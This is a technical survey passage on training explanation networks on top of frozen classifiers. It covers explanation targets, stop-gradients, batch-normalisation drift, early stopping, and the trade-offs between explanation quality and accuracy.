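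Human explanations are slow to collect. In one annotation project, four annotators each spent about 26 hours on the first round for 500 items. Many classification datasets therefore have labels but no explanations, and researchers have found faster ways to produce them.

One way to get explanations is to ask a language model. For its experiments on Facebook's Hateful Memes dataset, *CAuSE* used GPT-4o to write explanations of why memes were offensive. The prompt combined the meme's text, a machine-generated caption and a list of entities that Google's image-recognition service had found in the picture. Three evaluators rated 200 of the explanations and found 49% highly relevant, 33% partially relevant and 18% not relevant. They also reviewed the explanations for the 596 offensive memes in the test set and edited 297 of them. The paper's detailed account describes edits only to the test set.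 If the training explanations stayed as GPT-4o wrote them, about half were less than highly relevant. Either way, the reasons come from GPT-4o, which had no access to the classifier.

Explanation data can also come from rules that experts have already written. In *Weakly Supervised Multi-Task Learning for Concept-Based Explainability*, Belém, Balayan and colleagues (2021) worked on payment fraud at Feedzai, which stores each transaction with a list of the rules it triggered. They linked the rules to 14 concepts that fraud analysts use, and had experts check the links. The rule "User tried *n* different cards last week" maps to "Suspicious Customer" and "Suspicious Payment", so every transaction that triggered it gets both labels. This produced noisy concept labels for about 6 million transactions, compared with about 1,300 labelled by people.

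These labels record what experts generally find suspicious, using rules they wrote without looking at the individual payment. A rule can fire on a payment that the classifier classifies as harmless, or on a fraudulent one that it flagged for another reason. Belém and colleagues trained a single network that makes its decision from the predicted concepts, so the concepts affect the decision. If an explainer on top of a frozen classifier learned from the same labels, its concepts would have no effect on the classifier's decision.

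Attribution methods provide targets that do come from the classifier's behaviour. Situ, Zukerman and colleagues (2021), in a paper also called *Learning to Explain*, trained a fast explainer, L2E, to imitate slower methods such as LIME. For every training text $x$ they ran the classifier to get its predicted label $\hat{y}$, then ran the slow method to get a weight for each word, and stored the text, the label and the weights $w$ together:

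$$(x,\; \hat{y} = f(x),\; w = A(x, \hat{y}, f))$$

Here $A$ is the slow method. The explainer, a small transformer, receives the text with $\hat{y}$ added at both ends and learns to predict the weights. Exact weights can vary a lot from run to run, so in one version the explainer only sorts words into five groups, from strongly negative to strongly positive. If the weights for "This is a great movie" are 0.01, −0.01, 0.02, 0.9 and 0.06, the positive ones average about 0.25. "Great" counts as strongly positive because it is above that average, while "this", "a" and "movie" count as weakly positive.

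L2E took 0.15 seconds to explain 100 film reviews, while the six methods it learned from took between 0.7 seconds and 19 minutes. Its explanations could also be more faithful than the ones it was trained on. To test this, Situ and colleagues gave the classifier only the words that a method had selected and checked whether it made the same prediction as for the full text. On one set of film reviews, the words selected by Kernel SHAP led to the same prediction only 23% of the time, compared with 70% for the L2E explainer trained on Kernel SHAP's explanations. Situ and colleagues suggest that Kernel SHAP had too few samples for each review, while L2E could learn from all the training reviews together. L2E had little room to improve when the original method already scored well. On news articles, LIME scored 99% and the L2E explainer trained on its explanations scored 98%.

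L2E's targets explain the label the classifier predicted, so a wrong prediction causes no conflict during training. But the explainer can inherit its teacher's systematic errors, and Situ and colleagues acknowledge that the teachers are not always faithful. When the classifier judged whether short sentences were grammatical, hiding the words marked as important by a teacher or its imitator never lowered the classifier's confidence significantly more than hiding random words. L2E also outputs weighted words, so it has the same limits as any attribution. Researchers working with language models have gone further and derived targets from interventions on the model itself.

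### A misclassified example

Human targets cause the most trouble when the classifier is wrong, as with the vireo it mistook for a warbler. An example from e-SNLI illustrates the conflict. The premise describes a laughing child in a swing with a dark-haired woman standing behind her, and the hypothesis is "A young mother is playing with her daughter in a swing". The correct label is neutral, and the annotator wrote, "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother".

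Suppose a frozen classifier predicts entailment with a probability of 0.8 because the woman, the child and the swing all match. The explainer reads the activations behind that prediction. It has already learned how explanations of entailment are usually worded, so after the word "child" it gives "implies" a probability of 0.6 and "does" only 0.05. But the next word in the target explanation is "does", so the loss at this position is $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$. The update makes "does" more likely for these activations and "implies" less likely. The classifier is frozen, so it still predicts entailment. After enough updates, the explainer reproduces the target, and the full output is "entailment, because child does not imply daughter".

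The loss has therefore rewarded the explainer for finding traces of the true label in the activations and contradicting the classifier.

Camburu and colleagues keep the explanation consistent with the label by giving the explainer the label as its first word. This is the correct label during training and the predicted label in use. They trained the classifier and explainer jointly, but the technique would also work with a frozen classifier. In the swing example, the explainer would then train on the word "neutral", the explanation for neutral, and activations that had led to entailment. It can lower its loss by following the word and ignoring whatever in the activations favoured entailment. In use, it would receive "entailment" and might write that a woman with a child is a mother with her daughter. That explanation agrees with the prediction, but the explainer has put it together from explanations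 people wrote for other pairs, for which entailment was correct.

Park and colleagues report an example in which their answering model was asked "Does the guy look happy?" about a man who doesn't. It chose "yes", and the explanation was "because he has a smile on his face". The explanation is consistent with the answer, as they point out, but it doesn't help an engineer find the fault. The model may have mistaken something for a smile, or the explainer may have written what people usually write when the answer to such a question is yes.

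Evaluations often leave out explanations of wrong predictions. Camburu and colleagues and Kayser and colleagues had people grade explanations only where the prediction was correct. The overall score in the e-ViL benchmark gives zero to any explanation of a wrong answer, an assumption Kayser and colleagues call a simplification. Readers can therefore learn little from the published ratings about how explainers behave when the classifier is wrong, which is when a user most needs to know what it relied on.

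### Leaving out the explanations of errors

*CAuSE* deals with the conflict by filtering the training data. If the classifier is right on 700 of 1,000 examples, the explainer learns to write only from those 700 explanations. For the other 300, it gets no target sentence and trains only to reproduce the classifier's prediction. In the swing example, *CAuSE* would drop the sentence about daughters and mothers, and the remaining training signal would favour an output that leads to "entailment".

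This is a clear improvement, since no target contradicts the prediction any more. But the explainer never sees a human explanation of an error. When the classifier makes a mistake in use, the explainer has to rely on what it learned from explanations of correct predictions with the same label. For a harmless meme that the classifier had labelled offensive, CAuSE's explanation was "offensive because it promotes harmful stereotypes". The CAuSE paper treats this as the reasoning behind the mistake. It could equally be a stock phrase, since the explainer wrote that another meme, which was antisemitic, promoted negative stereotypes about Muslims.

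The filter may also remove fewer examples than the 300 in the illustration. Classifiers are usually more accurate on the examples they trained on than on new ones. If the explainer is trained on the same examples as the classifier, the classifier's mistakes will be rarer in that training than in use. Training the explainer on new examples would avoid this, but those examples would need explanations too.

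The filter also cannot detect a correct prediction that rests on a wrong reason. Annotators who wrote hypotheses for the original text dataset used words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" mostly in contradictions. Camburu and colleagues trained a network on the hypotheses without their premises, and it got 66 of 100 test labels right. When they trained a similar network to write explanations, only about 7 of 100 explanations were correct.

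Suppose the frozen classifier receives only the hypothesis as input. The premise is "A man runs along a beach", the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping", and the human explanation is that nobody can run and sleep at the same time. The classifier correctly predicts contradiction because of the word "sleeping", so the filter keeps the explanation, although the classifier had no information that anybody was running. At 66% accuracy, about two-thirds of the explanations would pass the filter, and any that compared the two sentences would misdescribe how the classifier made its prediction.

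*CAuSE* acknowledges that human explanations are only a stand-in for the classifier's real reasons, which nobody has. In one example, the classifier answered "yes" to the question "Is a storm going on?". The human explanation referred to dark clouds, but the explainer's was "yes because it is black and white". The paper suggests that the classifier may have relied on the photograph's lack of colour. Running the classifier on a colour version of the same scene would test that. If the suggestion is right, the explainer found a reason that was missing from the human explanation, but scoring it by similarity to the human text would penalise it.

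In a separate experiment, Situ and colleagues instead trained a classifier to depend on human reasons. They used film reviews in which people had marked the words that justified the rating. The classifier learned to predict the rating from the full review and to answer "neutral" when those words were hidden. This training links the prediction to the marked words, although the classifier may also use unmarked ones. The method works only for someone who can retrain the classifier.

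## How is the explainer trained without changing the classifier?

The explainer takes numbers computed by the classifier as input, so the two networks form a single chain of calculations during training. Training software normally works back along this chain and adjusts every weight that affects the loss, including the classifier's. To keep the classifier unchanged, an engineer has to stop gradients from passing from the explainer into the classifier. Some of the classifier's stored numbers can change without any gradient, so the engineer has to freeze those separately.

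### How the explanation loss reaches the classifier

Two networks with one weight each are enough to show the problem. The classifier multiplies its input $x = 2$ by its weight $w = 0.5$ to get the activation $z = 1$. It predicts class A if $z$ is below 2 and class B otherwise, so here it predicts A. The explainer multiplies $z$ by its own weight, $v = 1$, and outputs 1. The target explanation is the number 3, and the loss is the squared error:

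$$L_E = (vwx - 3)^2 = (1 - 3)^2 = 4$$

Both weights appear in this formula, so the loss has a gradient for each of them:

$$\frac{\partial L_E}{\partial v} = 2(vz - 3)\,z = -4, \qquad \frac{\partial L_E}{\partial w} = 2(vz - 3)\,v\,x = -8$$

The gradients are negative, so raising either weight would lower the loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, the factor that turns a gradient into a step, one joint update gives

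$$v = 1 + 0.1 \times 4 = 1.4, \qquad w = 0.5 + 0.1 \times 8 = 1.3$$

The same input now produces $z = 1.3 \times 2 = 2.6$, which is above the threshold, so the prediction changes from A to B. The explanation loss does not depend on which class is correct. The update increased $w$ only because a larger activation brings the explainer's output closer to 3.

The joint step brings the output to $1.4 \times 2.6 = 3.64$ and reduces the loss from 4 to 0.41. If only $v$ moves, the output is 1.4 and the loss is still 2.56. The explainer can approach its target alone, since repeated steps move $v$ towards 3 while $w$ stays at 0.5, but after ten steps $v$ has only reached about 2.79. With thousands of examples instead of one, an explainer that can't adjust the activations may never match all its targets.

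In a real network the same thing happens to millions of weights at once. If $r_\theta(x)$ is what the explainer reads and $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta L_E = \left(\frac{\partial r_\theta(x)}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_r L_E$$

The first factor is generally not zero, because the classifier's weights produce $r_\theta(x)$. Barratt gives this as the reason for stopping the gradient at $r(x)$, since otherwise training the explainer would modify the classifier and sacrifice accuracy. A stop-gradient passes its input through unchanged when the network computes its output, but counts as a constant when the software computes gradients:

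$$\mathrm{sg}(r) = r, \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{sg}(r)}{\partial r} = 0$$

In the small example, it replaces the −8 with zero and keeps the −4, so $v$ moves to 1.4 and $w$ stays at 0.5.

Joint training keeps the connection and adds a classification loss to keep the predictions stable. *CLSGen* (2026), for instance, uses one language model for both tasks. A small classification head reads the model's hidden vector at the end of the prompt, the model then writes an explanation followed by the label, and training minimises the sum of the two losses. In the small example, a classification loss would push $w$ back down if A were the correct class, and $w$ would end up at a compromise between the two losses. The compromise may be good, but the result is a new classifier whose accuracy has to be measured again.

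### InterpNET's two stages

Barratt's procedure runs two training loops in sequence. The first updates only the classifier's weights, using the loss on bird species, until the classifier stops improving on held-out data. The second updates only the explainer's weights, using the loss on sentences. It stops the gradient at $r(x)$ and uses the same kind of stopping rule as the first. Both loops use Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, and both limit the number of epochs (passes through the training data). The image features stay fixed in both loops because *Code to reproduce InterpNET* supplies them as stored vectors. According to the same source, training and evaluation take four hours or more on one Nvidia 1080 graphics card.

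Barratt also tried alternating between the two networks, and reports that the two-loop version was the simplest and worked best, but gives no figures. Alternating probably works less well because it changes the explainer's input while the explainer is learning. In the small example, $v = 3$ is correct only while $w = 0.5$. If the classifier trains for another epoch and $w$ moves to 1, the activation doubles, the explainer outputs 6 instead of 3, and it has to learn $v = 1.5$. Training the classifier to completion first prevents this, but a stop-gradient doesn't, because the classifier's own loss changes $w$.

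### More stages for language models

A pretrained language model has never received a classifier's activations as input, so an explainer built on one often needs several stages of its own. Apostolidis, Kaltsios and Mezaris (2026), in *Explaining Without Forgetting*, attach Qwen3-VL-4B, a language model that also accepts images, to existing detectors of manipulated faces. The detector stays frozen through four stages:

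1. The language model learns to answer whether a face looks real or fake, without any input from the detector.
2. An adapter learns the same task while the language model stays fixed. The adapter is a two-layer network that converts each location in the detector's last feature map into a vector that the language model can read.
3. The adapter stays fixed while the language model learns to use those vectors. It does so through LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to a network and leaves its original weights alone.
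4. The language model and the adapter learn from the training part of DD-VQA, a set of 14,782 questions and answers about 2,968 face images. Only this stage uses explanations.

In the last stage, the adapter's learning rate is a tenth of the language model's, so that training on the small explanation set doesn't undo what the adapter learned from the larger detection set.

These measures protect the detector, but the language model writes the verdict that the user reads. After the last stage, that verdict matched the detector's on 88% to 99% of 242 test images, depending on the detector and the image quality. At 88%, about one image in eight came with an explanation for a label that the detector hadn't given.

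The training data for the earlier stages can widen this gap. The detector LAA-Net was trained on real faces blended with altered copies of themselves. On a set of unfamiliar videos, it reached an AUC (the probability that it scores a randomly chosen fake above a randomly chosen real video) of 0.94. When the language model was trained for detection on similar blended faces, the combined system reached 0.92, not a significant difference. When the language model was trained on ordinary forgeries instead, the AUC was 0.83, and across the test sets the system's verdicts agreed with LAA-Net's only slightly more often than chance. LAA-Net's weights were the same in both cases. Apostolidis and colleagues conclude that the data for these stages should match the detector's training data.

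*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues, 2026) describes FOX, a system that detects AI-generated images and explains its verdicts. The first stage trains a detector on real and fake labels alone, then freezes it. In the second, a separate network learns to predict, from the detector's features, how a frozen text encoder would represent the reference explanation. In the third, a language model learns to write the explanation, first from the image and the verdict and then also from four vectors that summarise the detector's features. The prompt contains the frozen detector's verdict as a word, so the language model explains that verdict instead of making its own. Of the 89 million weights that FOX trains, 28 million determine the verdict, and these don't change after the first stage.

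### Changes that need no gradient

A classifier's predictions can change even when its weights are fixed. The most common cause is batch normalisation, a type of layer that subtracts a mean from its activations and divides them by a standard deviation. In training mode, the layer computes both from the current batch and updates running averages of the mean and variance, which it uses in evaluation mode. The running averages aren't learned through gradients, so a stop-gradient doesn't stop them from changing.

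Suppose a layer has a stored mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier predicts A whenever the normalised activation is positive. A photograph with an activation of 4.3 gets $4.3 - 4.0 = 0.3$, so the prediction is A. The explainer then trains on photographs whose activations average 6.0. If every new batch counts for one tenth of the running average, the stored mean is 4.2 after one batch and 4.38 after two. The first photograph now gets $4.3 - 4.38 = -0.08$, and the prediction is B. Every weight is exactly where it was. (In practice the standard deviation would move as well.)

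In the software library PyTorch, gradients and training mode are controlled separately. PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* warns that people sometimes confuse evaluation mode with a way of switching off gradients. The drift in the example comes from the converse mistake, in which an engineer switches off gradients for the classifier's weights, leaves the network in training mode, and assumes that nothing in it can change. A reply in the forum thread *BatchNorm with requires_grad=False and training=True in Validation* confirms that the running mean and variance still update in that case.

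*Transfer learning & fine-tuning*, a guide for the Keras library, lists four sets of numbers in a batch-normalisation layer. Two are trainable, and the other two hold the mean and variance. The guide's recipe for reusing a pretrained image network freezes the network and also runs it explicitly in inference mode.

Dropout, which sets a random selection of activations to zero during training, does less lasting damage than batch-normalisation drift. If dropout stays on, the same photograph produces different activations each time, so predictions vary from run to run and the explainer learns from noisier activations than it will receive in use. Switching to evaluation mode restores the classifier's original behaviour, but it can't undo batch-normalisation drift because the layer has overwritten its old averages.

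The optimiser can also change the classifier's weights. Many optimisers shrink every weight they manage by a small fraction at each step, and can do so even when the gradient is zero. It is therefore safer to give the optimiser only the explainer's weights. A different crop or image size would also change a frozen network's predictions, so Apostolidis and colleagues prepare each image for the detector exactly as in its original training and let the language model process its own copy.

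One test catches all of these faults. Before training the explainer, the engineer runs the classifier on a fixed set of inputs and saves the probabilities. After training, she runs the same inputs through the finished system and compares the probabilities as well as the labels. A drift from 0.95 to 0.80 on an easy photograph doesn't change its label, but similar drift could change the labels of many hard photographs. Tiny differences, such as in the sixth decimal place, can come from running the calculation on different hardware. Anything larger means the classifier wasn't frozen. If the explainer trains on stored activations from a single pass in evaluation mode, the classifier doesn't run during training, so most of these faults can't occur.

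Sarumi and colleagues trained explainers to write the reasons of individual annotators. For label prediction, they report a macro-F1 (the average of the labels' F1 scores, weighting rare and common labels equally) of 92.3 with their prompt-only explainer and 93.9 with their bridge. An earlier version of the classifier without explanations scored 70.5, and they attribute the improvement to modelling explanations. But no gradient passes from the prompt-only explainer to the classifier, and the classifier is frozen while the bridge trains. If the labels come from that classifier, training an explainer can't have improved them. The improvement must have another cause, perhaps how they trained the classifier this time or the probability thresholds for assigning labels, which they tuned on development data.

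### Early stopping

Early stopping ends training when a score on held-out data stops improving. After every epoch the program measures the loss on validation examples, which play no part in the weight updates. If the loss is the lowest so far, the program saves a copy of the weights. If a set number of epochs, the patience, go by without a new best, training ends and the program restores the saved copy. With invented numbers and a patience of 3, a run might look like this:

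| Epoch | Training loss | Validation loss | Epochs since the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.55 | 1.70 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.30 | 1.52 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.12 | 1.55 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 1.53 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 1.58 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 1.66 | 3 |

Training ends after epoch 8, and the program restores the weights from epoch 5. With a patience of 1, training would have ended after epoch 4, and the program would have kept the slightly worse weights from epoch 3. The training loss falls throughout, but from epoch 6 on the network gets worse at new examples, a sign that it is memorising the training examples.

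The main danger in training an explainer is that it will memorise its training examples, because explanation sets are small. Sarumi and colleagues adjust all of the about 250 million weights in the language model Flan-T5-base using 1,505 explanations averaging 14 words, which a model of that size could memorise. They train it for up to 50 epochs and use the validation loss to decide when to stop. Their development set has 187 explanations for 50 pairs of passages, so a few unusual sentences could shift the stopping point. Contradictions also make up 30% of the development set but only 19% of the training set, which favours stopping at an epoch when the explainer happens to explain contradictions well.

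Sarumi and colleagues use early stopping for the classifier. They stop training it when its macro-F1 on the development set hasn't improved for three epochs, then freeze it. The explainer can get from the hidden vectors only what they encode at that point, so a badly chosen epoch can't be corrected later without unfreezing the classifier.

FOX shows how much the choice of validation data can matter. Giakoumoglou and colleagues adapted a pretrained vision network for a single epoch, saved copies along the way and chose one to freeze. On validation images of the same kind as the training images, the AUC was about 0.999 whichever way they chose, so it was little help in distinguishing the copies. The copy chosen by this score had an AUC of 0.950 on fakes from five unfamiliar generators, while the one chosen using a separately collected validation set reached 0.997. The vision network reached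 0.988 without any adaptation, so adapting it and choosing a copy with the first validation set gave a worse result than leaving it unchanged.

Early stopping doesn't protect a connected classifier from the explanation loss. In the small example, the prediction changed at the first step, before any stopping rule could apply. Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested a similar setup, a version of FOX in which the detector and the explainer share some layers. Stopping early gave an AUC of 0.969 on unfamiliar generators and a BERTScore of 68.9 for the explanations. Training for longer improved the explanations slightly, to 69.5, but lowered the AUC to 0.945. Separate layers did better on both measures, with an AUC of 0.974 and a BERTScore of 72.1. With a frozen classifier, the explainer can train for as long as it keeps improving.

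### What to stop on

Validation loss is the usual measure for deciding when to stop training because it takes very little computation, but it is an imperfect guide to the sentences an explainer will write. The program computes it using the earlier words of the human's sentence, whereas in use the explainer has to continue from its own words. The loss is also sensitive to a few confident mistakes. For example, an explainer might give the correct word a probability of 0.45 at two positions and a wrong word 0.50 at both. It chooses the wrong word both times, and the average loss is 0.80. An epoch later, it gives the correct words 0.90 and 0.05. It now gets one right, but the average loss has risen to 1.55, so a program that stops based on the loss would keep the earlier version.

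Deciding when to stop training by a text-overlap score such as BLEU or CIDEr avoids this, because the explainer has to write full sentences on its own. But this method takes longer, and it could select an epoch at which the explainer writes "red beak" for "red eye" in otherwise perfect sentences.

Apostolidis and colleagues use neither. Even in the explanation stage, they keep the epoch with the best AUC for the verdict, calculated from the probabilities of the words "real" and "fake" on held-out questions. This guards against keeping a language model that gets worse at detection as it learns to explain. But the quality of the reasons after the verdict doesn't affect this choice, and they acknowledge that they don't measure how faithfully those reasons reflect the detector's evidence.

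None of the stopping rules described so far uses faithfulness, but one could. If the explainer highlights part of an image, the program could blank out that region, as Kanehira and colleagues did in their evaluation, and rerun the frozen classifier on the validation images after each epoch. With 1,000 validation images and 50 epochs, this adds 50,000 classifier runs, which take little compute for most image networks.

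Explanations written as sentences are harder to score, because there is no obvious way to remove "a red eye" from the classifier's input. Part of *CAuSE* learns to recover the predicted label from the explanation, and the share of validation examples on which it succeeds might serve as a score for deciding when to stop training. But that score would be easy to inflate. If the explanation begins "offensive because", the label can be recovered regardless of what follows. An engineer would at least have to remove the label words first. She would also need fresh examples for the final evaluation, since a score used to choose the epoch is no longer an independent test.

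It isn't known whether faithfulness peaks at the same epoch as the other scores. It may not, because an explainer trained longer on human sentences gets better at predicting what people usually write, whether or not it uses information from the classifier. In some explainers for language models, confabulation also increases with training.

### Comparisons of training schedules

FOX provides the most direct comparison of joint and staged training. Giakoumoglou and colleagues trained the detector and explainer together in one version, and froze the detector before training the explainer in the other. Both versions used the same vision network and training data. The staged version scored higher on both measures, with an AUC of 0.974 versus 0.934 on 14 unfamiliar generators and a BERTScore of 72.1 versus 68.9.

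Staged training did better on both measures, though the argument for freezing requires only that the detector keep its accuracy. It is harder to tell what improved the explanations, because the two versions differ in more than the flow of gradients. With the detector frozen, the researchers could choose its best checkpoint for detection alone and train the explainer for as many epochs as it needed. They also report a single figure for each version, without repeated runs, and BERTScore does not measure faithfulness.

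Apostolidis and colleagues kept the detector frozen throughout and varied the training that came before the explanation stage. On heavily compressed images, systems trained only on the explanation data reached an AUC of 0.85 to 0.89 for the verdict. Systems that had also gone through the detection stages reached 0.94 to 0.95, and their CIDEr scores were 24 to 31 points higher, up from about 360. The longer schedule also used far more data, which could explain the better detection. The reason for the better explanations is less clear, since the detection data contain no explanations. When the same language model was trained without the detector's features, adding detection training before the explanation stage lowered CIDEr by 47 points. The extra training therefore seems to improve explanations only when the language model has access to the detector's features.

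Older comparisons are less relevant than they look. For example, Guarrasi, Tronchin and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal Explainability via Latent Shift applied to COVID-19 stratification*, compared two training methods that both update the classifier. They predicted from chest X-rays and clinical data whether 820 patients would become severely ill. Their network contains two autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct each kind of data, and a classifier that reads the compressed versions. They trained the clinical autoencoder first, then the image autoencoder, then the whole network on the sum of all three losses. Accuracy in cross-validation was 76.75%, compared with 70.38% when they trained everything together from the start. Reconstruction error also fell, from 0.09 to 0.04 on the clinical data and from 0.07 to 0.03 on the X-rays.

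That result supports giving each part a good starting point. It isn't evidence about freezing, because the last stage changes every weight, including the classifier's. Guarrasi and colleagues describe the one-stage version as having no pretraining. If that also meant leaving out the 674,525 other chest X-rays used to pretrain the image autoencoder, some of the gap comes from having less data. Their network also has no explainer that learns from example explanations. It explains a prediction by shifting the compressed data until the predicted class flips, then comparing the reconstructions before and after.

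Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2025), in *IMPACTX*, describe a one-stage and a two-stage schedule for training a network to produce attribution maps, but ran only the two-stage one. They first train a classifier and use the attribution method SHAP to compute a map for every training image. They then freeze the classifier's feature extractor and train the remaining parts, including a new prediction layer. In the one-stage schedule, everything would train at once, and they would have to recompute the maps at every iteration. They allowed SHAP 2,000 evaluations per map, so one pass over the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, takes about 100 million evaluations. They also expected maps from the first epochs to mean very little, because many weights would still be close to their random starting values. Both are sensible reasons to train in stages, but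 Apicella and colleagues leave comparing the two schedules' results to future work.

Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Rational Multi-Modal Transformers for TCR-pMHC Prediction*, used explanations to decide which version of a classifier to keep. Their classifier predicts whether a T-cell receptor, a protein that immune cells use to recognise infections, will bind to a given fragment of another protein. They trained it for 500 epochs and, from epoch 300 on, compared choosing the checkpoint with the lowest training loss to choosing the one with the best explanations. To score the explanations, they ran an attribution method and checked whether the parts of the molecules it ranked as important were also the parts in closest contact in 274 known crystal structures. The two rules did about equally well up to epoch 350, but after that the checkpoints with the best explanations made more accurate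 predictions on an independent test set.

Li and colleagues trained no explainer network, but their method of choosing a checkpoint could carry over, since anyone who freezes a classifier has to choose which checkpoint to freeze. However, they compared it with a weak alternative, which was to choose the checkpoint with the lowest training loss. That favours checkpoints that have memorised their training data, whereas their own method used crystal structures, which provided information from outside that data. Early stopping on held-out examples of binding would have been a fairer comparison.

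## Is there a trade-off between explanation quality and classification accuracy?

Training an explainer on a frozen classifier does not change the classifier's predictions, so accuracy stays the same. But accuracy and explanation quality can still conflict. An engineer may pick a less accurate classifier because it is easier to explain, or keep the more accurate one and get worse explanations than a jointly trained network would have given.

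### InterpNET's deeper classifiers

Barratt stopped the gradient before it reached the classifier, yet the results for InterpNET look like a trade-off. Higher is better in every column:

| Hidden layers in the classifier | METEOR | BLEU | CIDEr | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (explainer reads only the probabilities) | 35.0 | 55.6 | 68.3 | 81.3% |
| 1 | 36.1 | 58.7 | 73.5 | 81.5% |
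| 2 | 37.9 | 62.3 | 82.1 | 79.0% |
| 3 | 31.7 | 47.3 | 54.3 | 76.7% |

Using a classifier with two hidden layers instead of one gave the explainer more input. It raised METEOR by 1.8 points and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Training the explainer did not cause the drop in accuracy, because Barratt trained each classifier separately and to completion on the bird species before training an explainer on it. Barratt attributes the drop to overfitting, since a deeper classifier has more weights and can memorise more of its training photographs.

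The other rows don't fit a trade-off. Accuracy and METEOR both rose from no hidden layer to one, and both fell from two to three. The first of these steps also gave the explainer the image feature, which may account for some of the improvement in its sentences. With three hidden layers, METEOR was lower than the 32.2 of a captioner that read only the image feature, although the explainer received that feature and other input as well. Barratt reports one figure per classifier, without repeated runs, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

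The best sentences may not require the less accurate classifier. Its second hidden layer gives the explainer a further-processed version of the image, but an engineer could instead keep the classifier with 81.5% accuracy and add the extra layer to the explainer. Barratt did not try this. If it produced equally good sentences, the trade-off would disappear. If the sentences were worse, the likely reason would be that the classifier's layer had learned from the species labels, which the explainer's layer would not be trained on. Somebody who adds an explainer to a classifier already in use doesn't face this choice, because the classifier's depth is fixed.

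### The price in explanation quality

Training a classifier only on labels does not push it to keep information about bone spurs or wing colours in a form that an explainer can easily read. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how much this matters on two tasks. One was grading arthritis in knee X-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other was identifying the 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. A concept bottleneck model first predicts the concepts and then predicts the label from those predictions alone.

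"Concept Bottleneck Models" compares its bottleneck models with linear probes trained on a frozen standard network that had learned only the labels. A linear probe is about the simplest possible explainer, since it computes each concept as a weighted sum of activations. On the X-rays, the root-mean-square error of the predicted concepts was 0.68 for the best probe and 0.53 for the bottleneck models. On the birds, the probe got 9% of the attributes wrong, with an F1 score of 0.77, and the bottleneck models got 3% wrong, with an F1 score of 0.92.

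The bird result is weaker evidence than it looks. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes, by majority vote, so anyone who knows the species can look up all 112. The standard network identified the species correctly for 82.5% of the birds. Suppose an explainer simply took the predicted species and copied its attributes from a table. It would make no mistakes on those birds. Even if it got half the attributes wrong on all the others, its error would be

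$$0.175 \times 0.5 \approx 0.088$$

which is slightly below the probe's 0.093. So the network did contain the information, and the linear probe failed to extract it. A larger explainer might have done better.

The X-rays are stronger evidence because two knees with the same grade can differ in their concepts, so the concepts can't be looked up from the grade. A non-linear explainer might close part of the gap here too, but Koh and colleagues tested only linear probes.

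Iwata and Yoshikawa (2021), in *Training Deep Models to Be Explained with Fewer Examples*, found a price of another kind. Their explanations consist of training examples: the classifier called this a cat because it resembles these ten pictures. A classifier $g$ and an explanation model $h$ share the same features $f$, and the explanation model makes its own prediction from the similarity between the input and $N$ stored examples:

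$$h(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N} \alpha_n\, f(x_n)^{\top} f(x)\Big)$$

The weights $\alpha_n$ give the influence of example $n$ on each class. If most of them are zero, a person can look through the examples with nonzero weights. Iwata and Yoshikawa count an explanation as faithful when $h$ and $g$ predict the same class. This test is lenient because two models can agree on a label for different reasons.

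In one version they trained $g$, fixed it, and then fitted $h$ to its predictions. In another they trained everything together on

$$\ell(y, g) + \lambda\, \ell(g, h) + \eta\, \Omega$$

where $\ell$ is a loss, $y$ is the correct label, and $\Omega$ grows with the number of examples in use. The fixed classifier was accurate, but an explanation model limited to a few examples often disagreed with it. Joint training gave much better agreement at comparable accuracy. Iwata and Yoshikawa show these results as curves without giving the figures, and their four datasets are small, with between 214 and 2,310 examples.

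The improvement comes from the middle term, which moves the classifier towards functions that a handful of examples can reproduce, whereas a frozen classifier stays as complicated as it was. Joint training alone was not enough, since it did worse on both accuracy and agreement without the penalty $\Omega$. When Iwata and Yoshikawa let the explanation model make the predictions, agreement was perfect by construction, but accuracy was low with few examples. There is a trade-off in this case because the explanation limits what the classifier can compute.

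Freezing the classifier doesn't always make explanations worse. In the FOX system for detecting AI-generated images, the version with a frozen detector scored higher than the jointly trained one on both detection and how closely its explanations matched the reference explanations.

### What joint training does to accuracy

Koh and colleagues found that learning concepts can help or hurt accuracy, depending on whether the network has to predict the label from the concepts alone. On the X-rays, the jointly trained bottleneck predicted the grade with an error of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for the standard network. On the birds, the bottleneck misidentified 19.9% of the photographs and the standard network 17.5%. A multitask network, which learned the same attributes but could use all its activations to predict the species, misidentified 16.2%.

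The multitask network is the closest match to a classifier and an explainer trained together, and it was more accurate than the standard network on both tasks. The drop in accuracy on birds therefore seems to come from the bottleneck rather than from learning the attributes. Koh and colleagues don't report how well the multitask network predicted the concepts, so its explanations might have been worse than the bottleneck's.

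To test what happens when the background stops being a reliable clue, they also pasted each bird species onto its own type of scene for training, then shuffled the scenes for testing. The standard network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. An attribute such as a black wing belongs to many species, so it appeared against many backgrounds during training, and the bottleneck depended less on any one of them. An explainer added to the standard network could at best reveal the network's reliance on backgrounds, but couldn't reduce it.

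The largest improvement comes from the payment-fraud work of Belém and colleagues, who report gains of 417.8% in detecting fraud and 9.26% in predicting the concepts that explain it. They measure detection as the share of frauds caught when the model wrongly flags at most 5% of legitimate payments. The best baseline caught about 15%. But it had trained on only 842 payments with concept labels from people, while the improved models had also trained on about 4.8 million with labels derived from rules. Belém and colleagues attribute the jump in detection to the larger dataset. They did not train a fraud detector on the 4.8 million payments without the concepts, so the experiment can't show whether learning to explain helped or hurt detection.

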